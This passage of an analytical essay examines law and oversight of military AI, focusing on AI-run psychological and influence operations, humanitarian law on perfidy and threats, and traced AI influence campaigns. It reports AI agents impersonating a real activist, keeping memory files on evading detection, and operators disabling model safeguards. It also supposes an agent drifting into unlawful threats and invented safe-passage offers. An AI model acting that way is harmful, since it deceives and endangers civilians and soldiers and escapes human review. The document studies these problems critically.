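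For a time, the United States had broader rules. National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024, came with a framework for AI in intelligence and defence. The framework banned some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights. For a list of "high-impact" uses, it required risk assessments, testing and human oversight. The framework came closer than the directive to requiring human control of surveillance, because its rules applied whether or not anyone used force.

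The White House memorandum of June 2026 rescinded that memorandum and its associated guidance. It ordered a replacement policy for AI in national security systems, again within 90 days, along with a classified annex. In the meantime, it requires AI in the "national security enterprise" to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor its operation and results and take corrective action. Agencies may not use it for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and commanders stay accountable at every level.

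These requirements apply to intelligence software and persuasion programs as much as to drones, which is their main advantage over the directive. But they add little protection. The ban on unlawful surveillance prohibits only what other law already prohibits, and the privacy protections refer to American citizens, so they don't protect people in a foreign city. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from a privacy group, accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum, which Nguyen and Horowitz assess in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, places accountability in the military chain of command and not with outside regulators. Soldiers know that chain well, and it gives each operation a responsible commander. But the people in it also want the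 operation to succeed, and civilians wrongly profiled by a program cannot complain through it.

Congress may write some of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. It would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the review process statutory, and would fill out the phrase with specific features:

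- supervision by human operators, with ways to intervene or end an operation;
- a fail-safe that allows manual control;
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge;
- records of how the system selected its targets.

The draft would also create a register of failures and near misses and forbid AI from deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon. But it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy. The office that would have to check whether systems work in realistic conditions faced a proposed two-thirds budget cut.

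The draft would change less for non-lethal systems than its reference to military AI suggests. It again gives commanders responsibility "over the use of force", and the Arms Control Association found its protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in rival Democratic proposals. Negotiators have since merged the committee's draft with the version the House passed in July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the agreed text on 8 December. The merged bill might not include every provision of the June draft.

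### The Political Declaration, REAIM and the General Assembly

Unlike the directive, several international documents cover all military AI. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. The declaration describes AI as able to guide a physical machine or perform tasks that "remain purely in the digital realm". That description includes software that sorts intercepted calls or writes propaganda, but the declaration has no rules specific to either.

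States that endorse the declaration commit to having senior officials oversee "high-consequence applications", which include but are not limited to weapons. They also commit to training personnel to understand what a system can and cannot do, and to resist automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output without checking it. They agree to test systems for well-defined uses and to keep the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. These measures would suit a persuasion program well. But each government decides which applications are high-consequence, and a government that regards messages to civilians as routine need not involve a senior official. The declaration is a political commitment and creates no legal duty.

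REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of summits started by the Netherlands and South Korea. The first, in The Hague in February 2023, produced a Call to Action that both the United States and China endorsed. It asks for safeguards and human oversight, and recognises that people have limited time and capacity to provide them. The Seoul summit of September 2024 went further with a Blueprint for Action, which China did not endorse. Under the Blueprint, people remain responsible and accountable for the effects of military AI and can never transfer that responsibility to machines.

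The Blueprint has two standards for human control. It calls for "appropriate human involvement" whenever armed forces develop, deploy or use AI, and mentions human judgement and control specifically in connection with the use of force. Intelligence and influence programs therefore come under the first standard, which is vaguer. An officer who writes the opening instruction and reads a monthly summary could arguably meet it.

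Support then fell at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, where 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a document called Pathways to Action. The United States and China, the two largest military powers, did not endorse it. The document affirms human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and encourages clear chains of command and, where security allows, exchanges of information about national oversight. None of the three REAIM documents is binding.

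The UN General Assembly has a wider membership but has asked for less. In December 2024 it adopted Resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea opposed. The resolution affirms that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies at every stage of a military AI system's life. It also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". That request gave states an official place to discuss influence operations and intelligence collection, which the Geneva group does not provide. A second resolution, in December 2025, arranged informal exchanges in Geneva during 2026.

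The resolutions do not prescribe any form of human control, and they are recommendations that do not bind states. Their most useful contribution may be the explicit reference to human rights law, on which the Geneva wording is vaguer. The 159 governments that voted for the earlier resolution would find it hard to argue that privacy and freedom of opinion are irrelevant to military AI.

### Civil AI law and its military exclusions

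Civil law has a binding rule on machines that manipulate people, which these documents lack. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort how people behave. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It covers systems with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, so a developer cannot avoid the ban by showing that the manipulation was accidental. The Act also prohibits systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security camera footage.

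The Act does not apply to AI marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor. Because the purpose must be exclusive, the Act covers persuasion software that a company sells to both an army and advertisers, and a military system that a police force later borrows for ordinary law enforcement.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention binds only the states that ratify it. One article requires them to protect people's ability to form opinions freely, which is directly relevant to influence operations. But the convention excludes matters of national defence. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international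 law, including human rights, and democratic institutions. This condition means the convention places more demands on intelligence agencies than on armies.

The legal argument for the exclusions is that neither organisation can regulate defence as it chooses. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to the member states, and the Council of Europe's statute puts national defence outside its scope. The preamble to the AI Act also states that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI. Secrecy is another reason, because documents and inspections that are reasonable for a bank's software could reveal to an enemy how an intelligence service works.

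Wartime persuasion also has different aims from advertising. Humanitarian law permits ruses, such as false information meant to mislead enemy forces, and a rule written to protect consumers could forbid some of them. Even the letter-writing program is hard to judge. If its messages lead a soldier to surrender and survive, it is difficult to say they caused significant harm, though they might have harmed his mother if they frightened her into driving to the front.

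The main weakness in this argument is its assumption that international law will provide the protections that the civil rules would have provided. Humanitarian law places few limits on persuasion and intelligence collection, and it barely applies in peacetime. The exclusions still apply in peacetime, and "national security" can cover a government's surveillance of its own population. European civil-liberties groups, including the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, opposed a blanket exemption for this reason. They could point to the EU's Court of Justice, which held in a 2020 case brought by Privacy International that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. That case concerned telephone and internet companies that had to hand over customers' data, so it does not settle how the court would treat an army's own software.

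The AI Act's military exclusion could be narrower. There are good reasons to exempt lawful ruses from the Act's ban on manipulation, but they do not justify dropping every rule on human oversight. The Act requires two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote facial recognition system before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. A military intelligence unit could apply the same check to a list of suspects without publishing how its software works, although a patrol under fire might not have time for it.

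## What humanitarian law says about psychological operations

The case for exempting armies from civil AI law rests on the assumption that international law will protect people instead. That protection is patchy for psychological operations, the influence operations that armed forces run. Humanitarian law generally permits persuasion and deception in war but forbids particular kinds of message, such as threats to kill prisoners. These prohibitions apply whether an officer or a program sends the message, but they do not require anyone to read it before it goes out.

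### Why armies may persuade and deceive

A leaflet or a text message is not normally an attack in the legal sense, so the strictest duties do not apply. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I, Article 48 does not forbid propaganda aimed at civilians either. The article requires the parties to direct their "operations" only against military objectives, and the commentary takes "operations" to mean those that involve violence, which excludes ideological and political campaigns.

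*Designing AI-Enabled Countermeasures to Cognitive Warfare* (2025) argues that the principle of distinction is hard to respect when a campaign targets a whole population. This is a reasonable moral objection, but it holds legally only if addressing civilians counts as attacking them, and states have long assumed that it does not.

Article 37(2) explicitly permits some deception. It provides that "ruses of war are not prohibited" and lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. A ruse is an act meant to mislead an adversary or make him act recklessly. It must not break any other rule of armed conflict or exploit the enemy's trust in legal protection. On D-Day the Allies dropped dummy parachutists over Normandy to draw German forces away from the beaches. Corn (2026) notes in *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* that the dummies landed in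 several places where civilians lived.

Just Security attributes humanitarian law's limited coverage of communication to its traditional focus on physical effects. Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha add that humanitarian law has no provision protecting truth, democratic processes or freedom of expression, although human rights law protects some of these even in wartime. There is also a humanitarian argument for permitting psychological operations, because a soldier persuaded by a leaflet to surrender might otherwise have been killed in an assault on his trench.

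Corn (2026), formerly the senior lawyer at US Cyber Command, concludes in *Cognitive Warfare* that using generative AI in information operations is not unlawful in itself and that humanitarian law leaves "substantial leeway" for such operations.

### Perfidy

Article 37(1) prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, which means leading him to believe that he is entitled to legal protection, or that he must grant it, with the intent to betray that belief. A soldier who feigns surrender and then shoots the men who come to collect him commits perfidy. Lighting campfires to make a unit look larger is not perfidy, because it does not lead the enemy to believe that anyone is legally protected.

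Article 37 prohibits perfidy only when someone is killed, injured or captured as a result. *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses* argues that, because the rule is so narrow, it fails in its purpose of stopping people from abusing legal protections and so eroding them. An article in Asia Times calls it perfidy to run a vaccination programme that secretly collects DNA so that an army can map insurgent networks. The mapping alone does not breach Article 37, but a raid that used the map to capture someone might.

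Lawyers also disagree about whether the ban on perfidy covers capture. The United States has not ratified the Protocol. Its military's manual on the law of war, as quoted in CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, says that inviting an enemy's confidence in legal protection "may not be prohibited" if the purpose is to capture him. The Statute of the International Criminal Court makes treacherous killing and wounding crimes but omits treacherous capture, according to the Case Matrix Network. The ICRC's study of customary law includes capture in the ban and applies the ban to civil wars too, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law.

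Article 38 is stricter about the red cross and similar emblems. It forbids their improper use whether or not anyone comes to harm.

### Threats, prisoners and occupied territory

Article 51(2) prohibits acts or threats of violence whose "primary purpose" is to spread terror among civilians. Most military operations frighten people without that being their main aim, so the rule doesn't cover them. In 2006 the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied the test to Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. It accepted that a campaign with several aims can still break the rule if terror is the principal one. Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha think that hacking a network to send false air-raid alarms could break the rule if the alarms are designed to keep inhabitants in a state of terror.

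Soldiers have less protection than civilians from threats meant to frighten them. An army may tell enemy soldiers that its artillery will kill them if they stay where they are, because they are lawful targets and the statement may be true. But Article 40 of Additional Protocol I forbids threatening an adversary that there will be no survivors, and threats to torture or kill soldiers after capture are also unlawful.

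Some rules forbid even accurate messages. Article 13 of the Third Geneva Convention protects prisoners of war from "insults and public curiosity". Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha explain that publishing a prisoner's photograph, letters or interrogation often breaks this rule, because anything that identifies him can shame him or put his family at risk.

*Geneva Convention IV* (1949) adds protection for civilians in the hands of an enemy power, chiefly those living under occupation. Article 27 protects them from threats of violence and from insults, and Article 31 forbids physical or moral coercion, particularly to obtain information. Under Article 51, an occupying power may not force these civilians into its armed forces. The article also bans "pressure or propaganda which aims at securing voluntary enlistment", which rules out even a truthful, polite recruitment poster.

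Humanitarian law separately protects aid organisations. Parties to a conflict must respect relief workers and allow relief operations they have agreed to. Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha accept that anyone may criticise an aid agency for misusing funds. But they think disinformation meant to obstruct relief work is hard to reconcile with these duties, especially if it is likely to provoke violence against staff.

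### Incitement and the Nicaragua manual

A party to a conflict also must not encourage others to break humanitarian law. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities* (*Nicaragua v. United States of America*), which deals with a psychological operation that went wrong because hardly anyone had read the text.

In 1983 the CIA supplied the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, with a Spanish-language manual called *Psychological Operations in Guerrilla Warfare*. The manual discouraged indiscriminate violence against civilians, but it gave advice on "neutralizing" selected judges, police officers and other officials after gathering the local population to accuse them. It also discussed the possible need to shoot civilians who tried to leave a town.

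Press reports attributed the manual to a low-level contract employee. A congressional intelligence committee investigated it, and the court quoted the committee's findings at length. The committee found that only the author had paid the manual much attention, that CIA officers should have reviewed it but did not, and that most CIA officials learned of it from the news. It concluded that "negligence, not intent to violate the law, marked the manual's history". According to one press report, the CIA then urged the rebels to ignore the advice and tried to recall the copies.

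The court nevertheless held that the United States had encouraged violations of humanitarian law. It considered whether it was likely or foreseeable that the people receiving the advice would commit such acts. The officials responsible for the manual had known at least of allegations that the contras were abusing civilians, and the CIA even said it had issued the manual to moderate their behaviour.

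A state that lets a program send incitement no one has reviewed could breach the same duty, since good intentions did not excuse the United States. The state would also find it harder to deny responsibility. The International Court of Justice declined to hold the United States responsible for the contras' own abuses because it found insufficient proof that the United States had effective control over those operations. A program, however, has no separate legal identity, so a government could not shift the blame to it.

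The court, however, based its finding of a breach on the manual's content and on what officials knew about its readers. It did not hold that failing to review a text is itself unlawful, so an army that sends thousands of harmless messages without reviewing them has not broken this rule.

### Constant care

Article 57(1) comes closest to regulating how an army runs a psychological operation. It requires "constant care" to spare civilians in the conduct of "military operations", a broader term than attacks. The ICRC's commentary defines the term as whatever armed forces do with a view to combat. A campaign urging enemy troops to surrender before an assault easily fits that definition, but a year of messages meant to discredit a government may not.

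Unlike the rules on precautions in attack, Article 57(1) does not list the steps that constant care requires or specify who must take them. A commander could argue that a well-designed filter satisfies the duty, and a critic could reply that only a person can judge what a frightened family will do, but the text does not firmly support either position.

It is also uncertain how far the duty extends to harm that someone else inflicts. Corn discusses software that generates false radar, heat or radio signatures to deceive enemy sensors. Suppose such a program makes an apartment block look like a headquarters and the enemy shells it. The Oslo Manual, an expert restatement of the law, makes a person who seizes control of an enemy weapon responsible for its use, in proportion to that control. Corn doubts that corrupting the enemy's information amounts to control, and warns that treating it as control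 might relieve the enemy of its own duty to verify targets. But he notes that, under the Manual, the deceiver's general duty of precaution may still apply if civilian harm is foreseeable. If it does, someone should at least know who lives at the false location before the program chooses it.

### Does an influence agent need a legal review?

Article 36 requires legal review of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". A letter-writing program is unlikely to count as a weapon, so the duty to review it depends on whether it is a means or method of warfare.

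On the broad reading, the program is at least a means of warfare. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that an AI system used for large-scale psychological operations functions as one whether it sits in a missile, a drone or a data centre. The Protocol's structure offers better support, because Article 37, which lists misinformation among lawful ruses, is in a section headed "Methods and means of warfare". CCDCOE describes ruses as a permissible method of warfare, and Corn, who stresses how much freedom the law leaves, calls information operations a "non-forcible method of war". If deceiving the enemy is a method of warfare, a new way of deceiving them is arguably a new method.

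On the narrow reading, means and methods are the tools and tactics forces use to inflict harm in hostilities. A program that writes letters is then closer to a printing press or a telephone exchange, which no one expects to undergo legal review. States that prefer this reading can also argue that surrender appeals are centuries old and that software merely delivers them faster. They can also object to the workload, since under a broader reading an army might have to review every translation tool and scheduling program in its press office.

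The broad reading seems better for a program that chooses its own recipients and rewrites its appeals in response to their replies. Such a program is faster than leafleting, and it also differs because no one decides in advance what the enemy will read. It is reasonable to exempt a tool from review if it only translates an officer's text.

A state that accepts the broad reading must still decide how to conduct its reviews. Yang (2025), in *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain*, observes that Article 36 leaves states some discretion over this. Writing about autonomous weapons, he notes disagreement over whether a review must cover later versions, software and training data, and whether a weapon should fail if it breaches law other than humanitarian law. The last question matters more for persuasion than for missiles, because many of the possible objections to persuasion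 rest on privacy and similar rights. Article 36 refers to "any other rule of international law" that binds the state, which favours counting such breaches.

*New Technologies, Armed Conflict, and International Humanitarian Law*, from a 2026 series by the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, recommends reviewing a capability as its users will employ it, not just the algorithm. For an influence agent, that would mean testing what it writes after weeks of replies and under real pressure to produce results, since a few sample letters from the first day would reveal little. A lawyer might still approve the agent, with conditions on its use, because most surrender appeals are lawful. Article 36 does not require anyone to check each message after approval.

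### A surrender campaign that goes wrong

Suppose the officer with the letter-writing program now has it write to the brigade's soldiers as well as their relatives. He measures success by the number of surrenders and lets the program revise its appeals based on what works. Its first messages promise decent treatment. After two weeks, messages that appeal to fear are getting more replies, and specific offers of escape are getting more still. The law is fairly clear about many of the messages the program might send.

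| What the agent sends | Recipient | Position under humanitarian law |
|---|---|---|
| A true promise of treatment as a prisoner of war | Soldier | Lawful |
| A false report that his commander has fled | Soldier | Lawful ruse |
| A warning that artillery will hit his trench tonight | Soldier | Lawful, because he is a legitimate target |
| A threat that nobody who fights on will be left alive | Soldier | Unlawful threat of no survivors |
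| A threat to torture her son after capture | Mother | Unlawful |
| A captured comrade's name and photograph | Hundreds of families | Probably unlawful exposure to public curiosity |
| An invitation to join the occupier's forces | Brother in an occupied town | Unlawful, however polite or truthful |
| The same invitation | Brother in a town his own government holds | Outside the ban on enlistment propaganda |
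| Advice to prove his loyalty by killing the village mayor | Soldier | Unlawful encouragement, if he might foreseeably act on it |

The two brothers receive identical words, so a filter that checks only the text cannot distinguish the lawful message from the unlawful one. A person or another part of the system must determine who controls each town that day.

Threats to bomb relatives are harder to classify. Suppose the program tells a mother that shells will hit her street unless her son surrenders by Friday. If she lives under the sender's occupation, Geneva Convention IV protects her from such a threat, whatever its primary purpose. If she lives in territory her own government holds, the main rule is Article 51(2), and primary purpose matters. The officer can argue that his primary purpose was surrender and fear only the means. A prosecutor could answer that if a campaign works by terrifying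 thousands of families, its primary purpose is terror, whatever the officer hopes to gain from it. The prosecutor has the better argument if the officer saw the threats and kept the program running. If he never read them, it is hard to attribute to him any purpose beyond the one in his original instruction. Carrying out the threat by shelling civilians would be unlawful in every case.

The false offers of safe passage raise the problem of intent more sharply. The program sends a soldier a message that he can walk home unharmed through a certain crossing at dawn.

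If troops are waiting there under orders to kill him, and the message led him to rely on legal protection, this is perfidy. If they capture him instead, Article 37 may still forbid it, but the American manual's position might permit it, and the International Criminal Court's Statute does not make it a crime. If the troops know nothing of the offer and shoot him as he approaches with his hands up, they breach Article 41, which protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender.

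Perhaps the most likely failure is that a language model invents the crossing it offers to enemy soldiers. Nobody is waiting for the soldier who accepts, and he steps on a mine or his own side shoots him as a deserter. Perfidy requires an intent to betray, and no person has one here, so the offer might count as ordinary misinformation. Yet other soldiers learn from it that offers of safety can get them killed, which is the harm the ban on perfidy is supposed to prevent. If the message had carried a red cross emblem, Article 38 would probably have made it unlawful even without proof of a death.

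If the program sends the same false story to the soldier's mother and she drives to the crossing to meet him, the perfidy rule is even less help, because it protects an "adversary" and she is a civilian. The duty of constant care still applies, and drawing her to a crossing that no one had checked looks like a breach of it. If the sender wanted a crowd of parents on the road to block an enemy column, Article 51(7) would also apply, because it forbids directing civilians' movements to shield military operations.

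The law gives much less guidance on who should have caught these messages. Article 82 of the Protocol requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary, but does not require the advisers to read propaganda. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent breaches by their troops and by "other persons under their control". A program is not a person, so the duty has to fall on the officer who runs it, and the article does not specify how often he must check its output. In any event, the state is responsible for what its armed forces send. Rules that depend on purpose or intent give the officer an incentive not to read the messages, because reading them may increase his liability. The foreseeability test in the Nicaragua judgment reduces that incentive for states, but it does not apply to individual guilt.

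### Whether the present rules are enough

Corn comes closest to defending the existing law, arguing that information operations are a lawful part of war and that the law already prohibits terror and incitement, whatever technology produces them. Yang similarly finds that much of the legal difficulty with military AI consists of questions that predate AI. The surrender campaign partly supports both views, because a human propagandist could have written every unlawful message in it, and the same rules would have applied.

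Pierrick Devidal, a policy adviser at the ICRC, agreed about most of the law in a 2026 post on the organisation's blog, but he was more worried. He accepts that humanitarian law already governs "cognitive warfare" and does not prohibit using AI to manipulate and deceive the enemy, so long as the operation respects its rules. He worries about effects that planners cannot predict or contain. Manipulated people may stay paranoid or violent after a war ends, and distrust may spread across borders. He also warns that destroying soldiers' trust in their superiors can weaken the discipline and chain of command that make troops obey humanitarian law. A brigade might then ignore an order to spare a village, although it might also surrender.

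Devidal therefore wants armed forces to build ways of preventing and reducing these risks into their doctrine and operations. He thinks they must be able to understand and measure an operation's secondary effects to ensure that it is legal. He also calls for compliance with human rights law, including freedom of thought, and for new legislation on "neuro-rights" where relevant.

His evidence is weaker than his legal argument. He concedes that real examples are hard to identify with certainty because the operations are meant to be invisible. He also groups text messages with brain stimulation, drugs and sound cannon, although permanent cognitive damage is a plausible worry with a device that acts on the brain and much less so with a letter. But his point about prediction does not depend on the more exotic technologies. The officer in the surrender campaign could not foresee what his program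 would write or how 6,000 families would respond, and an army that cannot foresee harm will struggle to show that it took constant care to avoid it.

Corn himself leaves that difficulty open, asking when responsibility arises if AI agents deceive in ways that may violate the law, and what precautions their users must take. The claim that current rules suffice is therefore strongest for the content of messages, where the prohibitions are reasonably specific, and weakest for supervision. Other law does not easily fill the gap. Yang notes that the ban on intervening in another state's affairs applies only where there is coercion, which is hard to find in an operation that changes opinions covertly.

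*Addressing the Gray Zone Between the Law of War and Information Operations* proposes tightening the rules on content by prohibiting information operations that threaten civilians' survival, including disinformation that impairs their ability to make informed decisions about it. The ban would not cover mere inconvenience, irritation or stress, and a proportionality clause would limit it to excessive harm. It could well cover the invented crossing that the program sent to the soldier's mother, but an officer who never opened the message would still not know that he had broken the ban.

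## Influence campaigns run by AI, and how well they persuade

Software can now carry out almost every step of an influence campaign, from opening fake accounts to answering the people who reply. People still chose the aims of the campaigns investigators have traced, and most of those reached few real readers. Experiments have found sizeable effects on opinion, but mainly among paid participants who agreed to talk to a chatbot.

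The evidence about which AI influence systems exist varies in strength. Purchasing documents show what buyers want, and sales brochures show what vendors claim to offer. Accounts and posts that investigators have traced are better evidence, though they seldom show whether anyone changed their mind.

### What armed forces and contractors have sought

US Special Operations Command (SOCOM), the headquarters for American special forces, wants AI agents for propaganda overseas. *Pentagon Document* (Biddle, 2025) describes a list of technologies SOCOM hoped to buy within five to seven years. One entry is for agents with "specialized roles to increase the scale of influence operations". The agents would read online discussion, reply in line with the operation's aims, "suppress dissenting arguments" and produce material for others to cite. They would also gather information about people who challenge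 the messages and write material tailored to them.

The wish list is not evidence that anyone built the system. SOCOM's spokesperson, Dan Lessard, told Biddle that the Pentagon's responsible AI framework requires "human oversight and decision-making", which could mean that a person approves each reply or only the campaign's goals. SOCOM said it wanted the software because its personnel cannot engage an online audience fast enough, so they would probably also struggle to read every reply before it goes out.

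Leaked documents describe a more complete system from GoLaxy, a Beijing company with links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Diplomat's *For Beijing’s Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) discusses an essay about the documents that two Vanderbilt University researchers, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, published in August 2025. The researchers say the software collects social media posts, builds psychological profiles of its targets, writes posts for lifelike personas and adjusts them as people react. The documents also included profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress.

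According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), internal documents suggest that GoLaxy was using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The company denied running a bot network or profiling people psychologically. Internal documents deserve more weight than a public brochure, but a company can exaggerate in both, and a vendor has a reason to understate how many staff its product needs. A profile of a legislator is also not evidence of a campaign against that legislator.

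### Campaigns that investigators have traced

In spring 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed a commercial service that ran more than 100 political personas. Software Plaza's *Claude AI exploited in global influence campaign using 100+ fake political personas* reports that the operators kept a structured record of each persona's activity and changing political views, so that the persona stayed consistent over months. Claude wrote the comments and decided when a persona should comment on, like or share a real user's post, while the operators' clients chose the political positions.

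*Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a New York Times report that ChinaTechNews republished, covers campaigns by Iran, China and two Israeli companies in which hundreds of AI agents both opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with political posts. American officials told the newspaper that agents built on Chinese models had rarely, if ever, handled every stage of a campaign before. In most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards that normally stop a model from doing such work.

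The same officials and researchers described the campaigns as crude. The Iranian accounts, which posed as ordinary Americans, still gained nearly 80,000 followers. In August, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed what was probably the same network. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026) reports that the removed network had 35 accounts and about 79,400 followers. Neither follower count shows how many of the followers were real or read the posts.

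The fullest public record is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers nine influence operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One of them is fairly close to the program that writes to soldiers' families. Its operators, whom Anthropic links to the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK, collected posts from over 500 social media channels and profiled people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political views and arrest history. They had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live political conversations with his contacts in his name. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they weren't talking to him. The impersonated accounts also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 people at once.

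That network was heavily automated but closely supervised. Its agents kept long-term memory files listing banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection, so they could keep producing content without someone directing each session. A committee approved material, and editors passed their corrections up to managers. An organisation can evidently automate the writing and keep an approval process, although this committee checked whether material was loyal to the message, not whether it would harm the people who received it.

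Another operator used Claude to recruit informants in Syria. Anthropic links the operation to Chinese state security, with low confidence, and believes a contractor ran it. The operator targeted people who might have access to Uyghur units that had recently joined the Syrian army. The operator took part in every conversation but spoke no Arabic and depended on Claude to understand what was said. Claude drafted the recruitment messages in Syrian dialect, translated replies as they came in and advised on how to continue.

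Iranian state bodies used Claude during the 2026 war with the United States and Israel. One network wrote messages in the voice of a Revolutionary Guards spokesman and attributed false claims to Western research institutes such as RAND. Most of the other operators in these disclosures were advertising agencies, technology firms, police, state media or lone activists. Many worked outside any armed conflict, so humanitarian law did not apply to their operations.

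The table sets out what software did, or was supposed to do, in the main cases.

| System and type of evidence | Steps given to software | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| SOCOM wish list (a request) | Following debate, writing, replying, tailoring messages to critics | Unspecified "oversight and decision-making" |
| GoLaxy (leaked documents) | Profiling targets, writing, adjusting to reactions | Probably the client's aims; approval of posts is unclear |
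| Service with 100 personas, 2025 (observed) | Writing, choosing when to comment, like or share, tracking personas | Political aims, set by clients |
| Iranian and Chinese agents, 2026 (observed, according to officials) | Opening accounts, writing, posting, coordinating | Aims, choice of model, removal of safeguards |
| Malaysian election platform (observed) | Profiling all 222 constituencies, running about 1,000 accounts, rewriting news, counting views | Whom to support or attack, and how many fake views to add |
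| MEK-linked network (observed) | Profiling individuals, writing, live conversation, scheduling | Doctrine, approval by committee, corrections |
| Bangladeshi fake news (observed) | Writing stories in batches, converting them to video, uploading on a schedule | Party line and tone, fixed at the start |
| Russian "Burke Institute" (observed) | Writing posts and replies | Most of the rest, including the website |
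| Chinese "cyber special operations" (operator's own reports, partly confirmed) | Some of the content, using locally run models | Planning and tactics, by hundreds of staff |

The last two cases come from OpenAI. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake think tank that copied real scholars' articles and published a "sovereignty index" favourable to Russia. Its operators used ChatGPT mostly to advertise its website. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers a user connected with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports on campaigns against dissidents. Both operations depended on a good deal of human work, so a campaign that uses AI text is not necessarily autonomous.

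### How far the campaigns reached

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate campaigns on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One is for content that stays in one community on one platform, and higher categories are for content that spreads further. A campaign's rating is weak evidence of whether people believed its content.

Most of the campaigns score low. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites. Anthropic found little sign that real readers engaged with the articles and rated the campaign Category Two. Two other operations spread further through outlets that already had an audience. One in the Central African Republic, run by a Russian speaker, reached Category Four because a local radio station broadcast its content every day. OpenAI put the other at the low end of Category Four because African news sites had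 published some of its articles.

The operator of a Russian content farm generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found that six different X accounts had each posted one. The most viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than the fact that AI wrote the text. Six tweets are a small sample, but the Chinese campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi fits the pattern. By late November 2025, none of the campaign's YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views.

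*Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report for the network-analysis company Graphika, found that in the cases it studied, AI helped influence operations produce material faster and on a larger scale. The report notes that researchers had expected AI to make these operations more sophisticated.

These disclosures probably give a distorted picture. AI companies see the operations that use their models, and often shut those operations down before they attract an audience. The companies can't observe a model run on private hardware, which is what a competent military would probably use. Platforms and researchers may also find clumsy campaigns more easily than careful ones. The disclosures are therefore good evidence that automated campaigns exist and often fail, but weaker evidence that all of them fail.

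### What persuasion experiments have found

The largest set of experiments is Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in Science in 2025. They tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. Those in the main treatment groups then talked to a model instructed to change their mind, and rated the statement again. Comparison groups had no such conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges, but they stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes.

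Conversation worked better than a written message. Its effect was roughly 40 to 50 per cent larger than that of a static 200-word text by the same model, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. The team then looked for what made some models more persuasive than others:

- extra training for persuasion raised the effect by as much as 51 per cent;
- the choice of instructions raised it by as much as 27 per cent, and the best instruction was simply to pack the conversation with facts and evidence;
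- using personal information about the participant added less than one point on average.

When everything was tuned for persuasion, a model shifted people's views by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points among those who disagreed with it at the start.

The team checked more than 466,000 claims that the models made and found that the methods that increased persuasion also tended to increase errors. In the most persuasive setting, close to a third of the claims were inaccurate. When the researchers told GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people, because telling a model to deceive did not make it measurably more persuasive. The errors more likely arose because a model told to supply many facts runs out of accurate ones.

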